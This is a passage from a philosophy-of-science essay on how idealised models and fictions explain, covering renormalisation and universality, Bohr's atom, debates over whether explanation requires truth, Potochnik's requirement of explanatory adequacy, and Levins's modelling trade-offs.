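Part of their motivation is that a pattern can need a different explanation from its instances. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman 2017) uses rainbows as an example. To explain the spacing of the bows in one rainbow, we might have to mention the sizes and shapes of the raindrops in that shower. But the spacing is always the same, even though the drops differ from shower to shower. A list of explanations for individual rainbows, however long, would not explain how that is possible.

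His main example is what happens to fluids near the *critical point*. If we heat water and steam together in a strong sealed vessel, the water becomes less dense and the steam denser, until at 647 K there is no longer any difference between them. For carbon dioxide the critical temperature $T_c$ is only 304 K. Just below it, however, the gap between the two densities shrinks in the same way in both substances:

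$$\rho_{\text{liquid}} - \rho_{\text{vapour}} \;\propto\; \left(\frac{T_c - T}{T_c}\right)^{\beta}$$

The exponent $\beta$ is about 0.33 for both, so each time we halve the distance to the critical temperature, the gap narrows by about 20%. As some magnets warm up, they lose their magnetism with the same exponent. In the standard model of a thin magnetic film, $\beta$ is 1/8, and halving the distance reduces the magnetism by only 8%. So the exponent depends on the system's symmetry and on whether it has two or three dimensions, but not on what it is made of.

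Physicists explain this with *renormalisation*, a way of repeatedly redescribing a system in less detail. We can model a magnet as a grid of arrows, each pointing up or down and tending to point the same way as its neighbours. We divide the grid into blocks of nine arrows and replace each block with a single arrow that points the way most of the nine do. We then shrink the new grid to the old spacing, work out how strongly the new arrows must influence each other to preserve the large-scale behaviour, and start again. Eventually we may reach a description that another round leaves unchanged, called a *fixed point*. Systems whose descriptions lead to the same fixed point belong to the same universality class.

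A simpler calculation shows how details can disappear. Suppose that one person tosses a coin many times, scoring 0 or 1, and another rolls a die. Each averages the scores in groups of nine, stretches the results back to their original spread, and repeats the process with the averages. Statisticians have a measure, excess kurtosis, of how far a distribution's shape departs from a bell curve, which scores zero. Averaging in groups of nine divides it by nine:

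| Excess kurtosis | Coin | Die |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | −2 | −1.27 |
| After one round | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| After two rounds | −0.025 | −0.016 |

The bell curve is the fixed point, and after two rounds the distributions for the coin and the die are both very close to it. The calculation for a magnet is much harder because the arrows influence each other, and it leads to a different fixed point.

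Renormalisation gives an impressive explanation of why water and carbon dioxide share an exponent, but it is less clear how well this kind of explanation fits the other examples. Kadanoff and Hasslacher both account for the lattice gas by its conservation laws and symmetry, without using renormalisation. Biologists who use Fisher's argument don't use it either, and Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, notes that Batterman and Rice don't say what method would take its place. Fisher's reasoning already shows why mating habits are irrelevant, since each offspring has one father however the males compete.

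### Lange's objections and McKenna's defence

Marc Lange's reply to Batterman and Rice, *On “Minimal Model Explanations”* (2015), points out that sharing a universality class is a symmetric relation. If being in the same class lets the lattice gas explain water's behaviour, it should also let water explain the lattice gas's behaviour. But scientists don't explain the behaviour of a simple model by citing a complicated real system.

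McKenna answers in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain. They are explaining a pattern that many systems share, and neither the lattice gas nor the water explains the other. They explain the pattern by demonstrating mathematically that the differences between the systems are irrelevant.

This answers the objection, but if the demonstration provides the explanation, the lattice gas is just one more system that follows the pattern. McKenna accepts this and says that the model by itself explains nothing. Batterman and Rice, however, had set out to say what makes the *model* explanatory. On McKenna's reading, they have described a good kind of explanation, but not a model that explains without resembling its target.

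Lange also argues that Batterman and Rice's account turns into the common features account they reject, since every system in a universality class leads to the same fixed point, which is surely a common feature. McKenna replies that not every account that mentions a common feature is a common features account. Batterman and Rice separate how accurate a model must be from why it explains. Leading to the same fixed point might help account for why the model explains, but it doesn't determine what a modeller must represent accurately.

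The reply is correct about how Batterman and Rice define their opponents, but the square grid suggests that Lange is closer to the truth about the lattice gas. Of two models that conserve the same quantities, only the one with the right symmetry flows like water. A modeller who wants to explain the flow of water therefore does know which features to get right, and water has those features too.

Lange's remaining objection, which concerns the three questions, is that if a symmetry explains how a fluid behaves, the explanation isn't void or incomplete merely because we can still ask why the fluid has that symmetry. Povich, who reached the same conclusion independently, adds that nearly all explanations would fail if they could never appeal to anything that itself needs explaining. He compares fluids to apples, tomatoes and bowling balls, which all roll down a slope because they are roughly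 spherical. There may be no good answer to why such different things are all spherical, but we don't need one to explain why they roll.

McKenna thinks that we must answer these questions before we can use the lattice gas to explain water, because until then the likeness between them might be a mathematical coincidence. Batterman likewise quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who held that if an exponent depends only on dimension and symmetry, the theorist's job is to explain why. Fisher also compared a good model to a political cartoon that captures its subject in a few strokes. Lange takes the comparison to support the view that models explain through the features they share with their targets. Batterman agrees that the cartoon has to keep the important features, but says that we still need to know why they are important.

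Both sides are partly right, because the three questions are not equally important. Someone who explains the flow of water by the conservation of momentum needs some reason to think that momentum matters and the shape of the molecules doesn't, but she doesn't need to know why momentum is conserved in water. Lange and Povich are right that an explanation can do without an answer to why different systems share a feature. Batterman and McKenna are right that we need grounds for treating the other details as irrelevant, though grounds for trusting an explanation need not be part of it.

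### Whether renormalisation answers the questions

Povich also argues that renormalisation can't answer the questions Batterman and Rice set. It shows *that* certain details are irrelevant, but they had asked *why*. For comparison, he mentions the cerebellum, which contains more neurons than the cerebral cortex but seems to be irrelevant to consciousness. Knowing this doesn't tell us why it is irrelevant.

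The comparison seems to understate what renormalisation shows. A neurologist may discover that the cerebellum is irrelevant to consciousness just by observing that patients remain conscious after losing it. The calculation for the coin and the die also gives a reason why the difference between them disappears, which is that every round of averaging divides their departure from the bell curve by nine. Povich grants in a footnote that, for the lattice gas, the line between showing that a detail is irrelevant and showing why it is irrelevant looks blurry.

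His argument works better against the claim that renormalisation explains why different systems share the features they do. Some liquid crystals contain rod-shaped molecules that tend to line up, so the liquid has a preferred direction and doesn't obey the ordinary Navier-Stokes equations. Renormalisation can show that such a liquid is not in the same class as water, but we have to examine its molecules to find out why it lacks water's symmetry. Similarly, Fisher's argument does not explain why sons and daughters require equal parental investment in sheep and mule deer but not in bees.

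Povich concludes that minimal models explain in a familiar way: they represent the features on which the behaviour depends, so they can be used to answer what-if questions about it. For fluids, these features are conservation, symmetry, and the fact that each particle affects only those near it. For sex ratios, the feature is the amount of resources needed to raise a son relative to a daughter. Renormalisation is an excellent method for finding these features, but he doesn't regard it as a separate kind of explanation.

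This seems the best account of the lattice gas. The model may be what Rice calls a holistic distortion, but it is accurate about the few things that the large-scale flow depends on. Batterman and Rice have the better case on the pattern itself. To explain how water, carbon dioxide and a magnet can share an exponent, we need to know why their many differences have no effect, as well as what they have in common.

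### Whether these explanations are causal

Batterman and the philosopher Alexander Reutlinger have argued that renormalisation explanations are not causal. Reutlinger accepts that the original description of a magnet gives causal information, because it records how the magnet's parts interact. But replacing nine arrows with one is not an event in the magnet, and the detailed description neither precedes nor causes the coarse one. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* argues more broadly that scientists often explain patterns by building a minimal model in the right universality class instead of looking for causes that the systems share.

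Sullivan (2019), in *Universality caused*, replies that a process of abstraction is not an event, but that an abstract description can still describe causes. When an aeroplane accelerates for take-off, a helium balloon in the cabin moves towards the front, and so would a hydrogen balloon. We can explain this shared behaviour without describing either gas in detail, and the explanation is causal, because both gases are lighter than air and respond in the same way to differences in air pressure. She contrasts this with a father who can't divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. His failure follows from arithmetic and would occur under any laws of physics, whereas fluids might behave quite differently near their critical points if the laws were different.

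Sullivan claims only to have shifted the burden of proof, and she has done that. As the coffee example showed, an explanation can leave out most of the causes and still be causal. But her reply is more convincing for one fluid than for the comparison between fluids. Heating a vessel of water causes the gap between the densities to shrink. Water and carbon dioxide have the same exponent partly for a mathematical reason, as with the coin and the die, and their having the same exponent is not an event that something caused.

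The answer also differs between the two minimal models. By Woodward's test, the amount of resources needed to rear a son is plausibly a cause of the sex ratio. Povich imagines injecting all the males in a population, in every generation, with something that raises their metabolism, so that they need more resources to rear. If sons came to need twice the resources that daughters do, Fisher's argument predicts that the population would move from equal numbers to one male for every two females.

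The conservation of momentum is different, because nobody can intervene on a law of nature to see how water would flow without it. But a programmer can break the law in a lattice gas by changing a collision rule, and Hasslacher reports that the particles then no longer flow as the Navier-Stokes equations describe. Researchers can therefore use the model to answer a what-if question about fluids that they could not answer by experimenting on a real fluid.

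## Whether an explanation has to be true

A programmer can use the lattice gas to learn why water flows as it does, although water is not made of particles hopping on a grid. Successes like this create a puzzle, because each of these claims seems right but they cannot all be:

1. An explanation must be true.
2. Many idealised models are false.
3. Those models explain.

Julian Reiss, writing about economics in 2012, called this the "explanation paradox" and argued that none of the proposed solutions worked. Aydinonat, in *The puzzle of model-based explanation*, sorts the solutions by the claim they give up. Catherine Elgin and Potochnik give up the claim that an explanation must be true. Anna Alexandrova denies that models explain, and compares them to recipes or templates that help economists formulate causal claims, which the economists must then test. Strevens and Uskali Mäki reinterpret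 the claim that models are false, and say that a good idealised model is accurate about everything that matters to the phenomenon being explained.

One can also accept all three claims and deny that they conflict, because a model could help someone explain something without being the explanation. Rohwer and Rice (2016), in *How Are Models and Explanations Related?*, treat models and explanations as sets of propositions and ask which propositions belong to both. A false assumption may then belong to the model but not to the explanation. They add that a model can produce understanding even if it is not an explanation, whereas Strevens has held that people understand a phenomenon only when they grasp its correct explanation. Aydinonat suspects that the puzzle is not real, because it arises only if we treat models as explanations or copy their assumptions into explanations without interpreting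 them.

This removes the contradiction but leaves open which true claims someone can take from a false model, and whether those claims are enough to explain anything. These questions are easy to answer for an ideal gas in a large container, where the false assumptions hardly affect the pressure. They are much harder when a false assumption seems to be the model's main idea.

### Bohr's atom

Hydrogen glows when an electric current passes through it, and a prism separates the visible light into a few sharp lines, including a bright red one at about 656 nanometres. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula that fitted the wavelengths, but he could not say why it worked. Niels Bohr offered a reason in 1913. He supposed that hydrogen's one electron circles the nucleus as a planet circles the sun, and that only some orbits are possible:

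$$\frac{mv^2}{r} = \frac{ke^2}{r^2}, \qquad mvr = n\hbar$$

The first equation states that electrical attraction holds the electron in its circle. Here $m$ is the electron's mass, $v$ its speed, $r$ the radius of the orbit, $e$ the size of the charge on the electron and on the nucleus, and $k$ the constant that sets the strength of electrical forces. The second equation restricts the electron's angular momentum to whole multiples of $\hbar$, which is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. Solving the two together gives the radius and energy of each orbit:

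$$r_n = \frac{n^2\hbar^2}{mke^2} \approx 0.053\,n^2 \text{ nm}, \qquad E_n = -\frac{mk^2e^4}{2\hbar^2 n^2} \approx -\frac{13.6}{n^2} \text{ eV}$$

An electronvolt (eV) is a unit of energy, and the minus sign means that it would take energy to pull the electron away. When an electron drops from the third orbit to the second, the atom gives off the difference as light:

$$13.6 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{9}\right) \approx 1.89 \text{ eV}$$

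Dividing 1,240 by this energy in electronvolts gives a wavelength of 656 nanometres, the red line. Drops from the fourth and fifth orbits to the second give 486 and 434 nanometres, where hydrogen also has lines. The figure of 13.6 comes from the electron's mass and charge and Planck's constant, so Bohr did not have to adjust it to fit the spectrum.

But according to standard quantum mechanics, which physicists developed in the 1920s, electrons have no such orbits. The theory gives only the probability of finding the electron in a given place. In Bohr's model, an electron in the lowest state stays exactly 0.053 nanometres from the nucleus and has an angular momentum of $\hbar$. In quantum mechanics its orbital angular momentum is zero, and there is about a 32% chance of finding it closer to the nucleus than Bohr's orbit. Yet quantum mechanics gives the same energies, apart from some very small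 corrections. This agreement holds only for atoms with a single electron, and Bohr's method fails for ordinary helium, which has two.

Strevens's defence of idealisation does not fit Bohr's model well. Unlike the economist's assumption that finding out prices costs nothing, Bohr's orbits do not exaggerate anything real, and they determine the energies in the model.

### When a fiction can explain

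Philosophers often call an assumption like Bohr's orbits a *fiction*, because it introduces something that doesn't exist instead of distorting something that does. Bokulich argued in *Explanatory Fictions* (2009) that some fictions can explain, and set out three conditions for this in *Models and Explanation* (2017). The explanation must make essential reference to the model. The model must correctly capture how what is being explained depends on other factors, so that people can use it to answer what-if questions. Finally, theory or experiment must show where the model applies and how far to trust it there, which Bokulich calls the *justificatory step*.

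Bohr's model does well on what-if questions. If we double the charge of the nucleus, for example, every energy becomes four times as large. This is the situation in a helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons. In such an atom, a drop from the sixth orbit to the fourth releases

$$4 \times 13.6 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{16} - \tfrac{1}{36}\right) \approx 1.89 \text{ eV}$$

which is almost exactly the energy of hydrogen's red line. Astronomers had in fact mistaken some of helium's lines for hydrogen's until Bohr identified them correctly. Balmer's formula would not have helped, because it contains nothing about the charge of the nucleus.

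Most of Bokulich's examples come from more recent physics. When physicists put atoms in a strong magnetic field, they found unexpected peaks in an analysis of the light the atoms absorbed. Each peak matched a closed path that an electron would follow away from the nucleus and back if it obeyed Newton's mechanics. The physicists knew that electrons have no such paths, but still said the paths explained the peaks. According to Bokulich, they value this method more for the insight it gives into the atom than for saving labour, since the calculations are often as hard as the fully quantum ones.

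Gordon Belot and Lina Jansson objected that an account which allows fictional electron orbits to explain may have to allow epicycles too. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy used epicycles to account for the way Mars sometimes seems to move backwards across the sky. He supposed that Mars travels on a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose centre travels round the Earth on a larger one. Bokulich (2012), in *Distinguishing Explanatory from Nonexplanatory Fictions*, replies that her account can distinguish the two cases, mainly through the justificatory step. Physicists have a theory that connects the paths of imaginary electrons with the behaviour of real ones, whereas astronomers have no accepted theory on which the motion of Mars depends on epicycles.

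However, epicycles are hard to exclude in this way. Ptolemy gave Mars an epicycle with 0.658 times the radius of its larger circle, and the Earth's distance from the sun is 0.656 times that of Mars. These ratios nearly match because the epicycle reproduces the effect of the Earth's motion round the sun. We could therefore write a key that translates statements about the epicycle into true statements about the Earth. But then we would be explaining Mars's backward motion by the fact that the Earth overtakes it, and the epicycle would only be a way of writing this down. A fiction seems able to pass the justificatory step when it stands for something true, but it is then unclear whether the fiction itself explains anything.

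### Two questions about the tides

Nguyen (2020) develops this doubt in *Do fictions explain?* using one of Bokulich's own examples. The difference between high and low tide is greatest when the sun and moon line up with the Earth, and smallest when they are at right angles. The usual explanation is that both pull on the sea with a gravitational force. According to general relativity, there is no such force, only the curvature of space and time.

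The explanation still gives the right answers. The sun's or moon's effect on the tides is proportional to its mass and inversely proportional to the cube of its distance. The sun has about 27 million times the moon's mass but is 389 times as far away, and 389 cubed is about 59 million, so its effect is 27/59 of the moon's, or 0.46. If the moon's effect is 1, the combined effect is 1.46 when the two line up and 0.54 when they are at right angles. We can also use the model to work out how the tides would change if the moon were closer.

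Nguyen points out that none of this requires the force to exist. The tides do depend on the masses and positions of the sun and moon, and the model represents this dependence accurately. The force matters only if someone then asks *why* the tides depend on them. He thinks anyone who says the fiction explains this too faces a dilemma. If we take the model literally, its answer is false and explains nothing. If we take "force" to mean whatever in nature has roughly the effects of a Newtonian force, the answer is true but no longer a fiction. Nguyen compares the model to a caricature that gives someone a large nose to show that he is nosy. People who understand the drawing conclude nothing about the size of his nose.

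Hydrogen gives off red light at 656 nanometres because its electron can have only certain energies, and the light carries away the difference between two of them. These energies depend in a definite way on the charge of the nucleus and the mass of the electron. This explanation is true, and it goes well beyond Balmer's formula. In *Bohr's theory of the hydrogen atom*, Ghins (2014) recommends accepting the energy levels and staying agnostic about the electron's path.

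Bohr explained these energies by saying that the electron's orbits have certain angular momenta, which is false. This claim is also harder to reinterpret than the force in the explanation of the tides. Newton's theory is an excellent approximation for the sun and moon, but classical orbits approximate an electron's behaviour well only when $n$ is large, and the red line involves levels 2 and 3. So Bohr's model explains the line but not why the levels have the energies they do. Bokulich herself accepts that the model's explanation may be less deep than the quantum mechanical one.

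She also says that we can use the model to work out how the spectrum would change if the orbits were elliptical. This is odd in light of Nguyen's distinction, because a real atom has no orbits whose shape could change. When Arnold Sommerfeld added elliptical orbits and the effects of relativity to Bohr's model in 1916, he obtained the correct formula for a tiny splitting of hydrogen's lines, but his explanation of it was wrong. Physicists now get the same formula from a theory in which the splitting depends partly on the electron's spin, a property that nobody had proposed in 1916.

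### Whether the fiction is only mathematics

Belot and Jansson raise a similar objection to Bokulich's newer examples. In their view, physicists start from quantum mechanics and prove theorems about approximate solutions. These theorems happen to contain some of the mathematics of classical physics, but Belot and Jansson don't think this makes classical physics part of the explanation. Bokulich answers that explanations are supposed to advance understanding, and that physicists gain more insight by thinking of the mathematics as describing paths.

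Physicists explain the spacing of a rainbow's bows partly in terms of light rays, which, according to the wave theory of light, do not exist. Belot says we need only the ray theory's mathematics, which someone could work out from the wave theory alone. Batterman replies that without the picture of rays meeting a drop, we would not know which conditions to impose at the drop's surface before solving the equations.

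Both replies give good reasons to think that people need the fiction to find or follow the explanation. They don't show that the explanation includes the claim that rays or orbits exist. Somebody may need a sketch to follow a proof in geometry even though none of the proof's claims are about the sketch.

Schindler (2013), in *Explanatory fictions*, sees a tension between Bokulich's claim that fictional models explain independently of quantum mechanics and her claim that they need justification, which quantum mechanics provides. He concludes that her account is unworkable as it stands. Bokulich replies that he uses "autonomous" in two senses, and that she never used the word herself. A model can give more insight than the theory that justifies it, just as a street map can be easier to use than the survey it came from. This seems a sufficient answer to Schindler, but it again makes the fiction's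 value depend on how well it conveys truths that come from elsewhere. Zorzato (2023), in *Fiction and Reality*, reassesses Bokulich's view and proposes that fictional models can partially represent some aspects of a physical situation.

Bokulich (2016), in *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth*, blames much of the resistance to explanatory fictions on the ontic conception, the view that explanations are things in the world. On that view, an orbit that doesn't exist can't be an explanation. But Nguyen's argument works equally well if explanations are representations, because it is about which parts of a representation explain and whether those parts are accurate.

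### The case against requiring truth

Elgin points out that successful science relies on laws, models and approximations scientists know to be untrue, and that these are not temporary defects. If we insisted on truth, we would have to reject much of our best science as "epistemologically unacceptable". She calls the useful ones "felicitous falsehoods" and concludes that what contributes to understanding need not be true, or even believed. She has also argued that understanding can improve when we move from one false theory to another. Copernicus wrongly thought the planets' motions were built from perfect circles, but someone who accepted his theory understood the solar system better than someone who accepted Ptolemy's.

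In *Abandoning Veritism* (2026), Potochnik argues against treating *veritism* or *factivism*, the view that explanation or understanding requires truth, as the default. Philosophers have mostly assumed that we should hold this view unless idealisations force us to give it up. She thinks it is at least as plausible that scientific explanations regularly fall short of the truth, and that factivists should have to show what we gain by denying this.

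She also argues that a false assumption can help *because* it is false. Biologists and political scientists use the same models from game theory to explain cooperation between bacteria and between governments. These models need some rule for how behaviour spreads, so they assume that each strategy spreads in proportion to its success. In fact, bacteria inherit genes, which governments do not have. If biologists replaced the assumption with the facts about bacterial genes, their account would be more accurate about bacteria, but it would no longer apply to governments and would hide the pattern that made it interesting. The false assumption also indicates that the way behaviour is really passed on does not disrupt the pattern.

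She then describes three features of science that she thinks factivism leaves unexplained:

- **Idealised explanations survive after scientists have more accurate ones.** Biologists still develop game-theoretic explanations although they have methods that represent genes more realistically. If truth were the aim, they should presumably keep falsehood to a minimum.
- **One phenomenon gets several explanations.** One biologist explains a cooperative outcome with game theory and another with population genetics. Scientists seldom combine such accounts into a single realistic one.
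- **Explanations reflect what researchers want to know.** In North America, mountain bluebirds settle early in areas that have burned, and more aggressive western bluebirds later displace them. One researcher may ask how access to resources drives the western birds to move in, another why some of them stay put, and another what makes them aggressive. Each question calls for different simplifications.

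The examples are convincing, but they count against a stronger view than most factivists hold. All three features would be surprising if science aimed to state as much truth as possible about each phenomenon. Factivists say only that an explanation must be true, which leaves scientists free to choose the truths that interest them. The bluebird researchers could all give entirely true explanations, so neither the third feature nor the existence of several explanations is in itself a problem for factivists. The survival of idealised explanations is better evidence against factivism, because scientists knowingly keep a falsehood that they could remove.

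### What factivists say about useful falsehoods

Factivists have several explanations of why scientists do this. Kareem Khalifa defends *quasi-factivism*, on which someone who understands a phenomenon must believe an explanation that is approximately true. Requiring only approximate truth allows for the small errors that nearly all scientific explanations contain. Khalifa sees idealisations as scaffolding that helps people with limited minds reach such an explanation. Potochnik can accept part of this view, since she agrees that the ideal gas law should be approximately true of the gases it is used to explain, but she denies that the assumptions behind the law, such as that molecules exert no forces on each other, have to be approximately true as well.

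Christopher Pincock is stricter. He holds that every proposition in a genuine explanation is true, and that idealisations are not among those propositions. On his view, a model that contains falsehoods can still explain if an appropriate truth underlies each of them. The truth underlying the assumption of an infinite population in genetics, for instance, might be that the population is large enough for chance to have little effect. Aydinonat objects, correctly, that we have no general method for finding these truths, but scientists often know how to find them in a particular case. Knowing when they can't is also useful, because it shows where a model stops explaining. Bohr's rule for angular momentum, for example, seems to have no appropriate truth underlying it, because it gives the wrong value for the lowest level.

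In Insa Lawler's version, a false model can enable understanding without being part of it. We extract truths from the model, and only those truths belong to what we understand. Potochnik objects that an idealisation is more than stage-setting, because it represents the world as different from how it is, and we learn something from that. But on her own account, we learn that inheritance does not disturb the pattern of cooperation, which is true if the explanation is a good one. Lawler can reply that this is the kind of truth we extract.

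Potochnik also considers the suggestion that idealised models are true of patterns. She agrees that they can be, but says this doesn't rescue factivism, because scientists are explaining the behaviour of real gases and real birds, and the models' assumptions are false of those. Aydinonat thinks Potochnik's position leads back to the original puzzle, because she requires a good explanation to depict what is really responsible for the phenomenon being explained, and she therefore still has to say how an untrue model can do that.

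Emily Sullivan and Khalifa concede the least to falsehood. They argue that idealisations, like calculators, have only practical value, because they make explanations easier to find and use but don't improve anyone's understanding. Lawler concedes more, allowing that a falsehood can have epistemic value (value for knowledge or understanding) because of the way in which it is false, even though it never becomes part of what we understand.

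### What the two sides still disagree about

Potochnik observes that both sides now accept that idealisations are valuable in explaining things and that an explanation must be accurate in some respect, a requirement she calls undoubtedly necessary. So neither side has to reject the ideal gas law as an explanation, or accept the lecturer's black holes in the cell as one.

To test whether any substantive disagreement remains, we could imagine one student who learns an idealised model and another who learns only the truths that Lawler would extract from it, including which factors make no difference and how large the errors are. If the second student can answer all the same what-if questions and knows why the answers are right, then the falsehood was not needed for understanding, though she may have taken much longer to learn without it. Sullivan and Khalifa would then disagree with Potochnik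 mainly about the word "epistemic". They would call the time saved by the first student a practical benefit, while Potochnik would probably call it an epistemic one, because she thinks of understanding as something that people with limited minds achieve.

The disagreement would be real if some falsehood gave understanding that no set of truths could give, however long anyone spent learning them. Batterman's candidate is the explanation of how a drop of water breaks away from a tap. The drop's shape at the moment of breaking is the same as for fluids of other viscosities and taps of other widths. Physicists explain this by treating the fluid as continuous, with no molecules, and their explanation relies on a mathematical singularity that exists only in a continuous fluid. Batterman concludes that an account in terms of molecules could not give the same explanation. But factivists can reply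 that the explanation makes a true claim about real water, which is that it behaves very nearly as a continuous fluid would until the neck of the drop is only a few molecules wide. This can be true even if no fluid is continuous. If they are right, the drop is not a counterexample to their view, and nobody seems to have produced a clearer one.

People disagree more sharply about Bohr's atom. Suppose a student says hydrogen's energy levels have the values they do *because* the electron's orbits have certain angular momenta. A factivist has to say she doesn't understand the levels, while someone who thinks fictions can explain at this depth may say she does. We can test her by asking for the orbital angular momentum of an electron in the lowest level. If she answers $\hbar$, she has taken the model literally where it is false. If she answers zero, she knows the orbits are a fiction and where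 to stop relying on them, but she also knows they can't be the reason for the levels. The philosopher Hans Vaihinger, who wrote a study of useful fictions in 1911, held that scientists must be aware that their fictions are fictions. He denied that fictions could explain anything, and he seems to have been right about the levels, even if not about the red line.

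## Tests for a partial explanation of a complex system

Bohr's account of the energy levels fails because it is false, but an explanation can also fail when everything in it is true. For example, someone might cite only a gene variant to explain why Laura, Potochnik's imagined smoker, took up smoking. Potochnik designed her minimum standard to exclude such explanations. It requires that adding the omitted causes would not undermine the explanation, though the explanation need not cite the strongest causes.

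### Putting the missing causes back

Let $E$ be the event, $C_{expl}$ the causal information in the explanation, and $C$ the event's full causal history. Potochnik begins with a simple condition:

$$\Pr(E \mid C_{expl}) \approx \Pr(E \mid C)$$

An explanation should make the event about as probable as it really was, but this condition is too weak, because an explanation can meet it and still leave out what was unusual about the occasion. Suppose a woman flips her kitchen light switch and nothing happens, because the breaker has tripped. She resets the breaker in the basement, and the light comes on. "She flipped the switch" meets the condition, because lights usually come on when people flip switches, and this one was also very likely to come on given everything that happened. But it doesn't mention that the breaker had tripped and that she reset it.

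Her final version, the requirement of *explanatory adequacy*, is

$$\Pr(E \mid C_{expl}) \approx \Pr(E \mid C_{expl} \,\&\, C_k) \quad \text{for every } C_k$$

where $C_k$ is any selection of events from the causal history. The tripping of the breaker belongs to that history, since it is what sent her to the basement, and we may add it without adding the reset. With probabilities chosen only for illustration:

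| Explanation | By itself | With the tripping added | With the whole history added |
|---|---|---|---|
| She flipped the switch | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| She flipped the switch and reset the breaker | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The shorter explanation fails because adding the tripping makes the light very unlikely to come on. The longer one already allows for the tripping.

Suppose that 30% of people with Laura's gene variant take up smoking, but that the figure is 80% among those who, like her, are also teenagers with troubled homes and friends who smoke. The variant then fails as an explanation by itself. An explanation that includes her circumstances may pass, and it can still include the variant even if removing it would only lower the figure to 75%. Under this requirement, geneticists must take the large causes into account, but they can still concentrate on a small one.

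An older rule had a similar purpose. Papineau (1985) considers an old man who takes a drug and recovers, although 90% of old people who take it do not. If we could pick any facts we liked, we could explain his recovery by the drug, and if he had not recovered, we could have explained that just as well by the drug and his age. The *requirement of maximal specificity* prevents this by making us mention every relevant feature of the situation. Potochnik asks for less, because she lets an explanation take a cause into account without mentioning it. An explanation can meet either requirement and still leave the event improbable. Once we include the man's age, his recovery has a probability of only 0.1, which is acceptable if that was its real chance.

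### How hard the requirement is to meet

Potochnik admits that "approximately" is vague. She thinks this is fitting, because the line between adequate and inadequate explanations is vague too, and she expects the required closeness to vary with the circumstances. That is reasonable, but the sign ≈ also leaves open how to compare the probabilities. Suppose a medicine raises the chance of a rare allergic reaction from one in a million to one in a thousand, and a patient who takes it has the reaction. The medicine is plainly why, even though leaving it out of the explanation changes the probability by less than 0.001. For improbable events, we therefore have to compare probabilities by dividing them rather than subtracting them.

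The words "for every $C_k$" create another problem. If the kitchen bulb burned out last March and someone replaced it, adding the burnout but not the replacement lowers the probability of light almost to zero, so even the longer explanation fails. Most events have many such repaired faults in their histories. Potochnik doesn't discuss this problem separately, but she says that assumptions and shared background knowledge can take causes into account. If everyone assumes that the bulb and wiring were in order when the breaker was reset, that assumption deals with all the earlier faults, because what happened in March no longer matters once we know that the bulb worked.

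Events close to the outcome are harder to deal with. Laura's history includes accepting a cigarette from a friend and lighting it, and adding this raises the probability from 80% to nearly 100%. Railton's milkweed has the same problem. After the spraying it had a 0.05 probability of surviving for 24 hours, but its history includes being alive after 23 hours, which made its survival very likely. Read literally, the requirement rejects Railton's explanation, although nothing seems to be missing from it. The simplest repair is to ignore the steps through which the cited causes had their effect. Accepting the cigarette is such a step. Her friends' smoking isn't, because her genes didn't cause it, so an explanation that cites only the variant still fails.

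Allowing assumptions may also make the requirement too easy to meet. Someone could say that Laura smokes because of her gene variant, *assuming* that her circumstances were the kind in which people with the variant take up smoking. Potochnik answers partly that the facts must support an assumption. Her explanation of the coffee assumes that the cup was poorly insulated, which it was. Similarly, the game-theory assumption that strategies spread in proportion to their success is false of genes, but it adequately represents their effect if the trait is heritable enough.

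But the assumption about Laura is true, so this answer doesn't exclude it. Potochnik's view that an explanation should show how widely a causal pattern holds gives a better reason to reject it. If a drink cooled because its cup was poorly insulated, we can check other cups and predict which drinks will cool in the same way. We can't use the assumption about Laura to predict which people will smoke, because we would first have to know which of them do.

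Strevens sets a stricter standard, on which the explanation of an event that was not a matter of chance must entail the event through a derivation that follows its causes. Any explanation that does this also meets Potochnik's requirement, because true premises that entail an event give it a probability of 1, which no further facts about its history can lower. Potochnik thinks Strevens asks too much, because many good explanations cite patterns that have exceptions. For example, "He has a Y chromosome" is a good answer to why a baby is a boy, but it doesn't entail that he is, since a child with a Y chromosome may not develop as a boy if the gene that starts the process is damaged. Strevens could add that the gene was intact and that nothing else interfered, but he would then be using a general assumption to cover unlisted causes, much as Potochnik does.

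Potochnik's requirement is also stricter than it may seem. If Laura's full history made it certain that she would smoke, an account that gives her smoking a probability of 80% may fail this requirement as well as Strevens's. Few explanations of human behaviour would pass unless "approximately" were read very loosely.

The requirement is also about single events, but scientists often want to explain a pattern that many systems share. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* discusses a model of flocking in which particles move at a constant speed and repeatedly turn towards the average direction of their neighbours, with some random error. When the particles are dense and the errors small, they all end up moving in the same direction. Birds, fish and bacteria show similar patterns, though the causes differ greatly. We can apply Potochnik's requirement to one flock on one day, but the pattern across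 species has no single history from which to choose a $C_k$.

### Generality, realism and precision

Ecologists have their own tests for explanations of patterns. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, imagines a complete model of a community of species whose numbers and genes are changing. It might need a hundred equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime each. The computers of the time could not have solved the equations, and Levins thought even a solution would have been a mass of symbols with no meaning for us. Faster computers help us solve the equations, but not measure the quantities or understand the answer.

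Ecologists therefore simplify, and Levins argued that a manageable model can't maximize generality, realism and precision at once. Many fishery biologists give up generality. They measure what matters to one species over a short period and predict its numbers accurately. Physicists who take up ecology tend to give up realism, and write exact equations that ignore factors such as the animals' age or the delay between eating and breeding. Levins preferred to give up precision. His models might assume only that one quantity rises with another, and predict only the direction of a difference, such as one between tropical and temperate species.

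Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that modellers can't always vary these three properties independently, so there is no necessary trade-off between them. Sometimes two improve together. Adding a limit on prey numbers to a model of unlimited prey growth makes it more realistic and also more general, since the old model is the special case in which the limit is infinite. In *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, Jay Odenbaugh answers that Levins was writing about the practice of building models, not about a logical relation between their properties. Levins said much the same, and added that he had never meant his three strategies to be a complete list. On this reading, the trade-off arises because modellers have limited time and mental capacity. That is a reason not to reject a general model for being imprecise, but it doesn't show that any particular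 simplification is harmless.

### A pesticide that helps the pest

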